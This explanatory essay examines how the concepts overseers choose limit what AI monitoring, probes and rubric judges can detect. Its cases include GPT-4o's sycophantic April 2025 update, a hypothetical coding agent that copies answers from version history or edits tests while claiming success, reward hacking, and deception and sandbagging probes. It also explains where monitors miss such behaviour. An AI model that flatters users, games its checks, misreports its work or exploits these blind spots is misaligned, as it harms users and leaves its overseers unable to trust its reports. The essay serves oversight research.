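# How the choice of descriptive vocabulary limits what AI oversight can detect

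## Where an overseer's vocabulary comes from and why it matters

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and intervening when it does harm. Developers and outside evaluators do most of it, largely on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can read every reply these models give, so overseers sort the models' behaviour by criteria they choose, such as accuracy or whether a reply would help someone build a weapon. The concepts they use to describe and sort behaviour are their descriptive vocabulary. It is a closed vocabulary if they fix it before seeing the behaviour, as they usually do. The choice matters because scores miss any difference between replies that the criteria don't cover, even one the overseer would care about a great deal if someone pointed it out.

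The headings come mostly from past harms and from guesses about how people will use the system. Both can lag behind events, as they did at OpenAI in the spring of 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By Monday it was rolling the update back. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples reported by users, including the model's warm approval of someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

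OpenAI makes such updates by training the model further, first on examples of good replies and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

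OpenAI then tested the candidate model with offline evaluations, which run a model on stored sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and further tests covered subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test in which it gave a small number of users the new version and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired replies and their patterns of use.

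The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no deployment evaluation tracked it. Research on two related problems, mirroring and emotional reliance, was not yet part of the deployment process either. The company weighed a few testers' concerns against the favourable numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. After watching early use for two days, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) on Sunday night. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

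OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true, since people can discuss a fault without formally recording it. The reporters add that the version OpenAI went back to was also among the versions that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic.

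The word "sycophancy" was already available in this case. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to ancient Athens. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". But the list of checks a new version had to pass before release did not include one for sycophancy. This failure differs from having no concept for a behaviour, misapplying a concept that is on the list, and running tests that never bring the behaviour out.

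Managers had a warning and overrode it, so the fault lay partly in their judgement. But the list helps explain why the warning was so easy to override, because it was a feeling with no number attached, and all the numbers were favourable. The A/B test could even record flattery as success, since users press the same thumbs-up for a compliment as for a correct answer.

OpenAI began to build the missing sycophancy evaluations into its deployment process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence, and would give hands-on testing more weight. It planned an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give direct feedback. The commitment on qualitative evidence is probably the most important for behaviours nobody has listed yet, because a tester's unease can now stop a release before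 anyone has built a measurement for the behaviour.

The new entry did lead to measurements. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the *GPT-5* system card listed lower sycophancy among the model's advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive: Basic Facts, Benchmarks, and the Model Card*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the card's figures. On a sycophancy evaluation where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

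OpenAI says the entry had been missing because people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. According to an internal OpenAI document cited in Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), life advice makes up 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of that is about relationships.

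### Counting a behaviour once it has a definition

The fullest count of sycophancy in conversations of this sort is in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. They sorted these into nine domains. An automatic classifier then assessed whether Claude, in each conversation, was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear.

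By this test, 9% of the conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they supplied about a third of all the sycophantic ones, and Anthropic chose them as the target for new training. It identified the kinds of pushback that drew sycophantic answers, such as supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic practice scenarios from them. In a stress test on real conversations that had earlier drawn sycophantic answers, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic on relationship guidance half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic cautions that it cannot say how much of the fall came from the new training data, and that its grader, itself a Claude model, may misjudge some conversations. Even so, Anthropic had far more evidence to work with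 than OpenAI had in April 2025.

The percentages depend on the definition of sycophancy as well as on the model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader, built at Meta, that counts only inappropriate agreement. It first labels the user's claim (valid, invalid, contested and so on), then asks whether the reply challenged a claim that needed challenging. One of its seven labels is for claims that rest on faith or values, which the researchers think should not be checked empirically. Anthropic's four points, as published, include no step for labelling the claim. A conversation in which Claude goes along with someone's religious conviction might therefore count as sycophantic under one scheme and acceptable under the other, so the 38% for spirituality may partly reflect the definition used.

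Changing the definition can even reverse a finding. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies three benchmarks to the same three families of open models at successive stages of training. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, which the models did less often after supervised fine-tuning than as base models. The second counts agreement with the user's stated opinions, which rose from the base model to the final one in every family. The third measures social sycophancy, in which there is usually no correct answer to check against, and the base models scored lowest. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) lists the components that earlier work had given social sycophancy, including affirming the user's feelings, taking the user's side in a moral conflict and accepting a doubtful framing, and adds that there may be others. The first benchmark therefore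 gives a different answer from the other two about whether training makes these models more sycophantic. The benchmarks also use different questions and grading models, so the definition is not the only thing that varies between them.

Small choices in the test script also affect the results. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined the first of those benchmarks, SycEval, in which a scripted user objects to the model's answer. Only some versions of the objection name an alternative answer. Naming one made replies more likely to follow the user, by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Batzner and colleagues found no study in their review that had measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

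### Four procedures, and who picks the concepts

Four of the ways overseers describe AI systems recur in the research on this problem. In each, a person or another model decides at some point what the description can contain.

Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the next word. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one labelled concept from those numbers. To build one for flattery, a researcher collects replies that flatter and replies that don't, records the activations for each, and fits a formula that gives the flattering ones higher scores. The researcher chooses the concept when labelling the examples, before any fitting starts. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. With 100 flattering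 replies and 100 plain ones there are 10,000 possible pairs, and a probe that ranks the flattering reply higher in 9,000 of them has an AUC of 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC is evidence only about flattery, not about whatever else the activations may contain. Simon Willison's weblog noted in May 2024 that Anthropic had found a feature for "sycophantic praise" in one of its own models, so signs of this behaviour could be read from at least one model's activations a year before the GPT-4o update.

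In rubric scoring, a language model called a judge scores another model's output against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights. If accuracy carries 5 points, clarity 3 and warmth 2, a reply that is accurate and warm but muddled gets 7 out of 10. Nothing outside those three criteria affects the score. Whoever writes the criteria chooses the concepts, and the writer can be a model. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a new rubric for each prompt, another judges replies against it, and the scores are used in training.

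Using a score to steer training creates a risk of reward hacking, which means raising the score while moving away from what its designers wanted it to measure. Georgetown Law describes the GPT-4o case as reward hacking. The wording of a criterion can encourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model against 20 such rubrics, and against 20 opposite ones that played down the same values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the first set and 36.93% with the second. The gap was modest, but it appeared for all 20 pairs. The researchers had picked values likely to produce a gap, and with randomly chosen values the effect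 went in both directions.

Rule extraction aims to produce a summary that a person can read. The overseer condenses many examples of a system's behaviour or preferences into explicit rules built from stated concepts, such as "prefers the longer reply unless the user asked for a short one". Before anyone fits a rule, someone has to list the features it may mention. The same paper by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes close to a worked example, using collections of human choices between chatbot replies. They first described the replies by one feature, how far each agreed with the user. In one collection, HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable in 24.9%, which suggests a simple rule that people like agreement. Then they added a second feature, whether the user's claim was valid, and found that the rule was too simple, which the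 first feature alone could not have shown. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was strong in a second collection, Chatbot Arena, and slightly reversed in a third.

A monitor is a person or program that checks an AI system's actions for signs of misbehaviour while the system is in use, typically by comparing conversations or logs with a set of categories and passing on matches for closer review. Whoever draws up these categories chooses the concepts the monitor uses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that at the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking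 place. It has since added searches for suicide and self-harm. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team also analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. There is no comparable figure for the spring, when the company was not measuring this.

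## When a vocabulary hides a behaviour

Probes, rubrics, extracted rules and monitors all replace a piece of behaviour with a shorter description of it. The simplest such description is a list of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 runs of a coding agent, an AI system that edits a program until its tests pass. For each run, the company records whether the agent edited the tests and whether it claimed success at the end. Each run then has one of four descriptions. In general, k yes-or-no concepts allow at most 2^k descriptions, so ten concepts allow up to 1,024 and twenty allow about a million. Graded concepts also allow a limited number of descriptions, such as 125 for three criteria scored from 1 to 5. Behaviours that receive the same description form a cell.

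### Runs that share a description

Two runs are in the same cell if the agent left the tests alone and claimed success in both, however it fixed the bug. In the first run, it might work out the fix itself. In the second, it might search the project's version history, find an earlier commit (a saved state of the code) that contains the answer, and copy it. The company wants an agent that can fix bugs nobody has fixed before, so it would count the second run as bad if someone pointed out the copying.

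When two runs have the same description, no calculation that starts from the descriptions can tell them apart. If d(x) is the description of run x, and d(x) = d(y), then f(d(x)) = f(d(y)) for every function f, whether f is a simple count, a neural network or a language model that summarises the week's results.

Combining the concepts doesn't help either. "Claimed success and did not edit tests" picks out one whole cell, and "edited tests or claimed success" picks out three. Any phrase that combines these concepts with "and", "or" and "not" includes all of a cell or none of it. This is a basic result in rough set theory, the mathematics of classifying things by a limited set of attributes. *Expected Confidence Dependency* (2025) defines two objects as indiscernible if they agree on every chosen attribute. In *A Framework for Intelligent Medical Diagnosis* (2013), a set is definable if it is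 a union of classes of indiscernible objects. So the company can describe the difference between good and bad runs only if no cell contains both.

The logician Alessandro Padoa published a test for this kind of failure in 1902, and *Definition II* (Suppes, 1991) explains it. A term cannot be defined from the other terms of a theory if two interpretations satisfy the theory's axioms and agree on all the other terms but differ on that one. Suppes applies the test to a small theory of preference and indifference with two options, where each option is indifferent only to itself. In one interpretation the first option is preferred to the second, and in the other the second is preferred to the first. Indifference is the same in both, so it cannot define preference.

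The test is simpler for the coding agent. The company looks for two runs that agree on every listed concept but differ in whether the agent copied the answer. One such pair proves that the listed concepts cannot define copying. Finding no pair in a sample proves much less, since a pair may appear with the next run. If no such pair exists among all possible runs, the concepts can define copying, because the company can list every combination of concept values that occurs with copying and join them with "or".

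The vocabulary limits only what the company can compute from the descriptions, so an engineer who opens the full log can still see the copying. The copying may also show up in the totals, since an agent that starts to copy answers may claim success more often. But if copying merely replaces honest fixes, the totals stay the same.

### The least possible error

Some mixed cells matter more than others. In the example, 105 of the 1,000 runs are bad, and they fall into the cells as follows.

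| Edited tests | Claimed success | Runs | Good | Bad | Smaller of good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 900 | 840 | 60 | 60 |
| yes | yes | 50 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| no | no | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 895 | 105 | 65 |

A rule that uses only the descriptions has to treat every run in a cell alike. It makes the fewest errors when it follows the majority in each cell, which leaves the minority runs misclassified. The lowest possible error is therefore the sum, over all cells, of the smaller of the good and bad shares. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, 2012) uses the same formula, with probabilities in place of counts, to choose the clinical signs that best identify scrapie, a brain disease of sheep.

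Here the sum is 65. The rule that achieves it flags only the runs in which the agent edited the tests and claimed success. It catches 45 of the 105 bad runs, misses the 60 with a copied answer, and raises five false alarms. No rule based on these two concepts can make fewer errors.

Now the company adds a third concept, "reads earlier commits", which splits the large cell into one of 70 runs, 60 of them bad, and one of 830 runs, none of them bad. Flagging the 70 as well as the original 50 catches all 105 bad runs and reduces the lowest possible number of errors to 15, all false alarms. Ranking runs by the share of bad runs in their cell gives an AUC of 0.73 with two concepts and 0.99 with three, counting ties as half.

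The least error gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, but they are seldom equally serious. In the large cell there are 14 good runs for every bad one, so the company should flag the whole cell if it considers a miss more than 14 times as serious as a false alarm. It would then catch every bad run even with two concepts, but someone would have to review 950 runs, compared with 120 with the third concept. Neither vocabulary has a cell that contains only bad runs, so even with three concepts no description can show that a run is bad without further checking.

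The number of cells matters less than where their boundaries fall. A single concept such as "cheated on the task" would make only two cells and leave no error if it were always applied correctly, but someone has to be able to apply it. The calculation also needs a verdict on each run from outside the vocabulary, such as an engineer's reading of the log. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) presents a related measure, the completeness score, which estimates how much of a model's predictive accuracy a set of concepts can recover.

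### Adding concepts when labels are scarce

Adding a concept never raises the lowest possible error, because a rule doesn't have to use it. Kuncheva and colleagues prove this cell by cell. A new concept divides a cell's good and bad shares between two smaller cells, and the minority shares of the new cells never add up to more than the minority share of the old one. The guarantee holds only when the longer list contains every concept in the shorter one. A list of 40 concepts can do worse than a list of five if it leaves out one of the five.

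A concept is also hard to judge by itself. With no concepts, the best policy in the example is to flag nothing, which gives 105 errors. "Claimed success" alone still gives 105, so a company that tested its concepts one at a time would discard it. "Edited tests" alone reduces the errors to 70, and adding "claimed success" reduces them to 65, because the five runs in which the agent edited tests without claiming success were all good. Kuncheva and colleagues give an example in which the second concept reduces the error by more than the first did, and they warn against stopping as soon as a new concept seems to add nothing.

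The guarantee applies to the best rule, which the company has to find from labelled examples. Suppose an engineer has time to read only 20 of the 1,000 runs, chosen at random. There is about a 23% chance that none comes from the crucial cell of 70. If the company adds ten more concepts that have nothing to do with cheating, that cell may split into as many as 1,024 pieces, and almost all of them will contain no run that the engineer has read. If the rule treats each piece separately, the company will have no labelled examples for deciding how to classify runs in those pieces.

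*Bayesian Classification and Feature Selection from Finite Data Sets* (2013) demonstrates the effect with simulated data, adding pure noise features to a classifier estimated from 1,024 samples of each class. As the number of features grew, performance on fresh samples approached chance, where the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. Engineers call this the peaking phenomenon, or the Hughes paradox, in which accuracy rises with the first few features and falls as more are added.

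Most practical methods reduce this problem by pooling evidence across cells. Kuncheva and colleagues had no case records, only experts' estimates of how often each sign occurs with each disease, so they assumed that the signs occur independently once the disease is known. With 20 concepts, that assumption reduces the number of values to estimate from about two million to 40. It also makes it impossible to learn that two signs together indicate something that neither indicates alone. The copying in the example may well be such a case, since the agent behaved honestly in ten of the runs in which it read earlier commits.

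Reviewers' attention is limited in a similar way. Suppose a monitor checks each run against 30 concepts and flags any match, and each check wrongly flags 1% of good runs, independently of the others. About 26% of good runs will then be flagged at least once. In the example, that means more than 230 false alarms alongside 105 bad runs, so a reviewer with time for 100 cases will spend most of it on good runs. A longer list is useful only if the company also has the resources to apply it.

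### How training makes a gap worse

If an agent behaves the same way whatever the company records, it is partly luck whether the company's descriptions distinguish its bad behaviour from the rest. This changes if the company uses the descriptions in training.

Suppose the company rewards runs in which the agent claims success without editing the tests. Copying an answer then earns the same reward as working one out, so if copying succeeds more often, training will make it more common. Say that in the 45 bad runs of the second cell, the agent stops editing tests and copies the answer instead. The first cell then has 945 runs, of which 105 are bad, and the second has five, all good. The least error rises from 65 to 105, and the rule that achieves it flags no runs. The number of runs with edited tests falls from 55 to 10, which the company could easily mistake for progress.

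Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about a robot that maximises a score mentioning only some of the attributes of the world a person cares about. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. If the robot settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one, which would raise the score, so it would not yet have settled.

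In their example, the designers of a content recommender value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so the best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the recommender is scored only on revenue and engagement, and no amount can go below zero, it ends up with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1.

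In this example the loss is limited. A second theorem gives the conditions under which losses are unlimited. Roughly, gains in some attributes must be unable to keep making up for ever deeper cuts in another, and an unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can end up better off by revising the score at intervals, which in effect keeps the vocabulary open.

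Their robot gives no weight to anything the person wants beyond the score. Language models probably give some weight to unmeasured qualities because of the rest of their training. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this with a number λ between 0 and 1, which represents how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. A quality with true importance w has a weight of (1 − λ)w if the evaluation omits it, and λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation includes it with reward weight r. With λ at 0.8, an unmeasured quality keeps a fifth of its proper weight, and every measured one keeps more. An agent with limited effort will therefore put too little into whatever the evaluation omits. This follows almost directly from the weights that Wang and Huang assume. They ran no experiment, so the size of the effect in real systems is an open question.

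They also argue that the omissions multiply as agents gain tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. If every pair of tools interacts, there are at least 55 things to check with ten tools and 210 with twenty, counting each tool and each pair. A company that adds a fixed number of checks for each new tool will fall behind. The copied answers are an example of this problem. Reading the version history and submitting a fix are both ordinary actions, but the agent copied the answer from the history into its fix.

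A judge could instead read the whole run and give a single overall score. A score that tracked everything the company cared about would be a perfect target, just as the single concept "cheated on the task" would leave no error. Wang and Huang therefore seem mistaken in arguing that a single number makes matters worse because it compresses everything into one dimension. The practical worry is whether any judge can produce such a score.

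### Four kinds of miss

An overseer can miss a bad behaviour for different reasons, which need different fixes. Once someone has found a case, asking these three questions in order will usually identify the reason.

1. Did the test ever produce the behaviour? If it occurs in none of the tested runs, it is an unelicited behaviour. Perhaps the test gave the agent no access to the version history, so that it had nothing to copy from. No vocabulary would have helped, and the company needs a different test.
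2. If the behaviour did occur, does a listed concept cover it when a careful person applies the written definition to the full run? If so, the miss is a misapplied term. "Reads earlier commits" may have been on the list while the judge saw only the final code.
3. If no listed concept covers it, did the overseer already have a concept for it? Policies, incident reports and staff messages from before the test are the places to look. If one of them describes the behaviour, the miss is an unlisted term, and otherwise it is a missing term.

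Sycophancy in GPT-4o was an unlisted term by this test, because OpenAI's own Model Spec already told its models to avoid it.

Someone has to go back to the runs to answer the second and third questions. The descriptions are not enough, because the record of a run with a copied answer shows no edited tests, a claim of success and nothing else of note, whether the concept is misapplied, unlisted or missing.

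For the second question, sending the runs to another judge to see if it agrees with the first is a weak check, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", classifiers that give probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, for which human judgments were available. Where one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The results were broadly similar whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or a whole rubric at once, and when more expensive models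 replaced them.

Some of these shared errors may not come from misapplied terms. On six of the seven sets of outputs with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern. If so, the judges may have applied the criterion as written, while the raters used a slightly different concept that nobody had put into words.

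The third question is hard to answer because people can describe almost any behaviour in old words once they have seen it. "Copies the answer from version history" contains no new word, yet the idea may never have occurred to anyone at the company. A stricter test is to give the earlier document to someone who has not seen the case and ask them to use it to sort a mix of good and bad runs. If they can, the company had the concept. If the document says only that agents should be honest, they may well fail, and it would be fairer to call the term missing.

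### What feedback reveals about an overseer's values

A misapplied term does further harm when developers also use the overseer's judgments to teach an AI system what people want. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developers had known that the evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp, they could have credited the approval to grasping instead. The paper examines how widely this idea can be applied.

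The overseer in their model has a finite set of features, which are the concepts that bear on how good a run is. Each feature has a positive or negative value to the overseer. The overseer's ontology gives the true strength of every feature in every possible run, even where the overseer could not work it out. A second function gives the strength the overseer believes each feature has after looking at something, such as a video or a piece of code. The true value of a run is the sum, over all features, of true strength times value. The feedback is the same sum, but with believed strengths instead.

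In one of their examples, the overseer fails to detect a vulnerability in code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer values working code at 10 and a vulnerability at −50. The agent writes long programs that work but each contain a vulnerability. The overseer never notices and gives each program 10, although its true value is −40. From this feedback the trainers can infer that working code is worth 10, but they learn nothing about the value of a vulnerability, because −50, 0 and 50 all fit the evidence equally well.

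Lang and Forré state exactly how much remains unknown. Let R be the list of feature values, Λ the table of true strengths and E the table of believed strengths. The true values of all runs are ΛR, and the feedback is ER. Adding v to R leaves the feedback unchanged if Ev = 0, but changes the true values by Λv. The remaining ambiguity is therefore Λ(ker E ∩ V), where ker E is the set of all v for which Ev = 0, and V is the space of value lists that the trainers consider possible from the start. In the example, v can be any change to the value of a vulnerability.

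The ambiguity disappears when every such v also gives Λv = 0, so that whatever the feedback leaves open makes no difference to any possible run. Lang and Forré then call the model complete. This happens, for instance, if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the overseer has at some point believed to be present. In the example, one short program with a vulnerability that the overseer notices would be enough. The overseer gives it −40, the trainers subtract the 10 for working code, and they can then apply the resulting −50 to the long programs too.

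The method depends on knowing what the overseer believed. Suppose the overseer misses a vulnerability in a long program and gives the program a 10. If the trainers assume the overseer saw the vulnerability, they will conclude that vulnerabilities are harmless. Trainers make much the same assumption in ordinary training on human feedback whenever they treat a rating as a judgment of what actually happened.

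In practice, nobody has a full list of an overseer's features, let alone of the beliefs that go with them. Lang and Forré therefore introduce "belief model covering". A substitute model covers the true model if it can represent every pairing of true values and feedback that the true model allows. This holds if each of the overseer's features is a weighted sum of the substitute's features, with the same weights working for true and believed strengths. If the substitute is also complete, the trainers can use it to recover the right values without knowing which concepts the overseer uses.

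Lang and Forré suggest building such a substitute from the internal features of a large AI model, since these may be rich enough to contain most human concepts as weighted sums. The proposal is preliminary and untested. A richer set of features also has more unknown values to determine, so making the model complete takes more varied feedback, just as a finer vocabulary takes more labels. Because the model adds up the values of separate features, a preference that depends on a combination, such as liking agreement only when the user's claim is valid, needs its own feature.

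The approach is best suited to misapplied terms, where the overseer has the concept but fails to recognise an instance, and helps less with missing terms, where the overseer lacks the concept. Trainers could include copying from version history as a feature that the overseer never suspects, but no feedback would then depend on that feature, so its value would stay ambiguous until someone showed the overseer a case.

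## Choosing what a probe looks for

Lang and Forré's proposal assumes that a large model's activations contain most human concepts in a readable form. Researchers usually read these concepts with probes, one concept at a time. Recent tests of whether a probe detects the concept it is labeled with have mostly focused on lying and deception.

### Building a deception probe

A company that wants a probe to detect deception by its chatbot first has to decide what counts as deception, and researchers differ on that. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, and explicitly exclude statements that are true but misleading. If a customer asks whether a used car was ever in an accident and the chatbot truthfully answers only that it passed its last inspection, the answer isn't a knowing falsehood. Role-play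 is another borderline case. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a model playing a flat-earther as lying when it says the Earth is flat, because it says otherwise in its default role as an assistant. Under the definition in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the same statement would not be a lie if the model had sincerely taken on that belief.

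Next the company needs contrasting examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on a widely copied design that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. In each example, the researchers insert a simple factual statement, true or false, as the model's reply. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The reply is identical in both versions, so the label records only which instruction the model received. The model itself does not choose to deceive anyone in any of the examples.

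The company then chooses a layer and a set of tokens (words or pieces of words) from which to record activations. The Apollo design drops the last five tokens of each reply, so the activations come from a point such as "The blue whale is the", before the statement has become true or false. This keeps the falsehood itself out of the training data, since the aim is to capture the intention to deceive.

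The next step is to fit the probe. A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b by multiplying each activation in the list h by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant b. Logistic regression, the usual method, finds weights that give high scores to the examples labelled deceptive and low scores to the others. It can use any signal that separates the two groups. Suppose h has only two numbers. The first is 1 when a reply is false, the second is 1 when a reply breaks an instruction, and in the training examples both are 1 for lies and 0 for honest replies. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) then all separate the groups perfectly, and the company would have called any of the three a deception probe. On new examples in which the true replies break an instruction and the false ones obey it, the three probes have AUCs of 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively.

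A probe raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. The Apollo design sets the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary conversations exceed it, so the threshold depends on which conversations the company treats as ordinary. The Apollo team reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at that level. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which took the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing set. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can rank replies well but still perform poorly at the chosen threshold.

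The last step is a test on new data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Apollo team tested whether their probes could detect Llama 3.3 70B concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues give the AUCs as above 0.96. This was encouraging because the training examples were as simple as facts about whales.

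### One probe or sixteen

The same recipe did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. The mean AUC was 0.689. It was 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a set in which the model is under pressure to deny facts it knows. On that last set, the probe more often than not scored an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie.

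To find out why, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and tokens. The instruction pair, which puts the contrast between honest and deceptive into words, accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the factual statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. These shares depend on the options tried, which included only three layers, but the instruction pair accounted for a similar 71.0% in a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B.

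They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. They also tried 34 pairs that varied the wording without targeting a type of deception. The best single probe, chosen on samples from three of the test sets, raised the mean AUC by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each test set instead raised it by 0.108, to 0.797.

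The larger gain is an oracle result, meaning the researchers used the test labels to choose the probe. They ran every probe on each labelled test set and reported the highest score. A company monitoring live conversations has no labels and must pick a probe before it knows whether a conversation contains a bluff, a concealment or nothing wrong. It can match the probe to the deception only if it knows in advance which type to expect.

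The probe with the highest score may also have come first partly by luck, so Natarajan and colleagues made two checks. In the first, they split each test set in half and picked the best probe on one half. It also came first on the other half in 45% of cases, against 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. In the second, they generated a fresh test set for each type and tested the probe of the same name. It beat the original recipe for 12 of the 16 types but was among the top three for only eight. Knowing the type therefore helps, but a probe's name is not a reliable guide to which probe will work best. Some probes also gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85 among those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies.

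An alternative is to train one probe on all the varied instruction pairs together. Cooney and colleagues tried this on 31 models. Median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others.

### Deception absent from the training data

A probe may miss an unfamiliar kind of deception because the activations contain no trace of it, or because the probe gives that trace too little weight. Yoo and Skapars (2026) distinguish these cases in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other sets. Its AUC was 0.874 on one insider-trading set, 0.706 on a harder one and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then fitted new probes to the test sets, using only the 100 directions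 along which the role-playing activations varied most (the top principal components). The AUCs rose to 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained the signal, but the first probe had put its weight on other directions.

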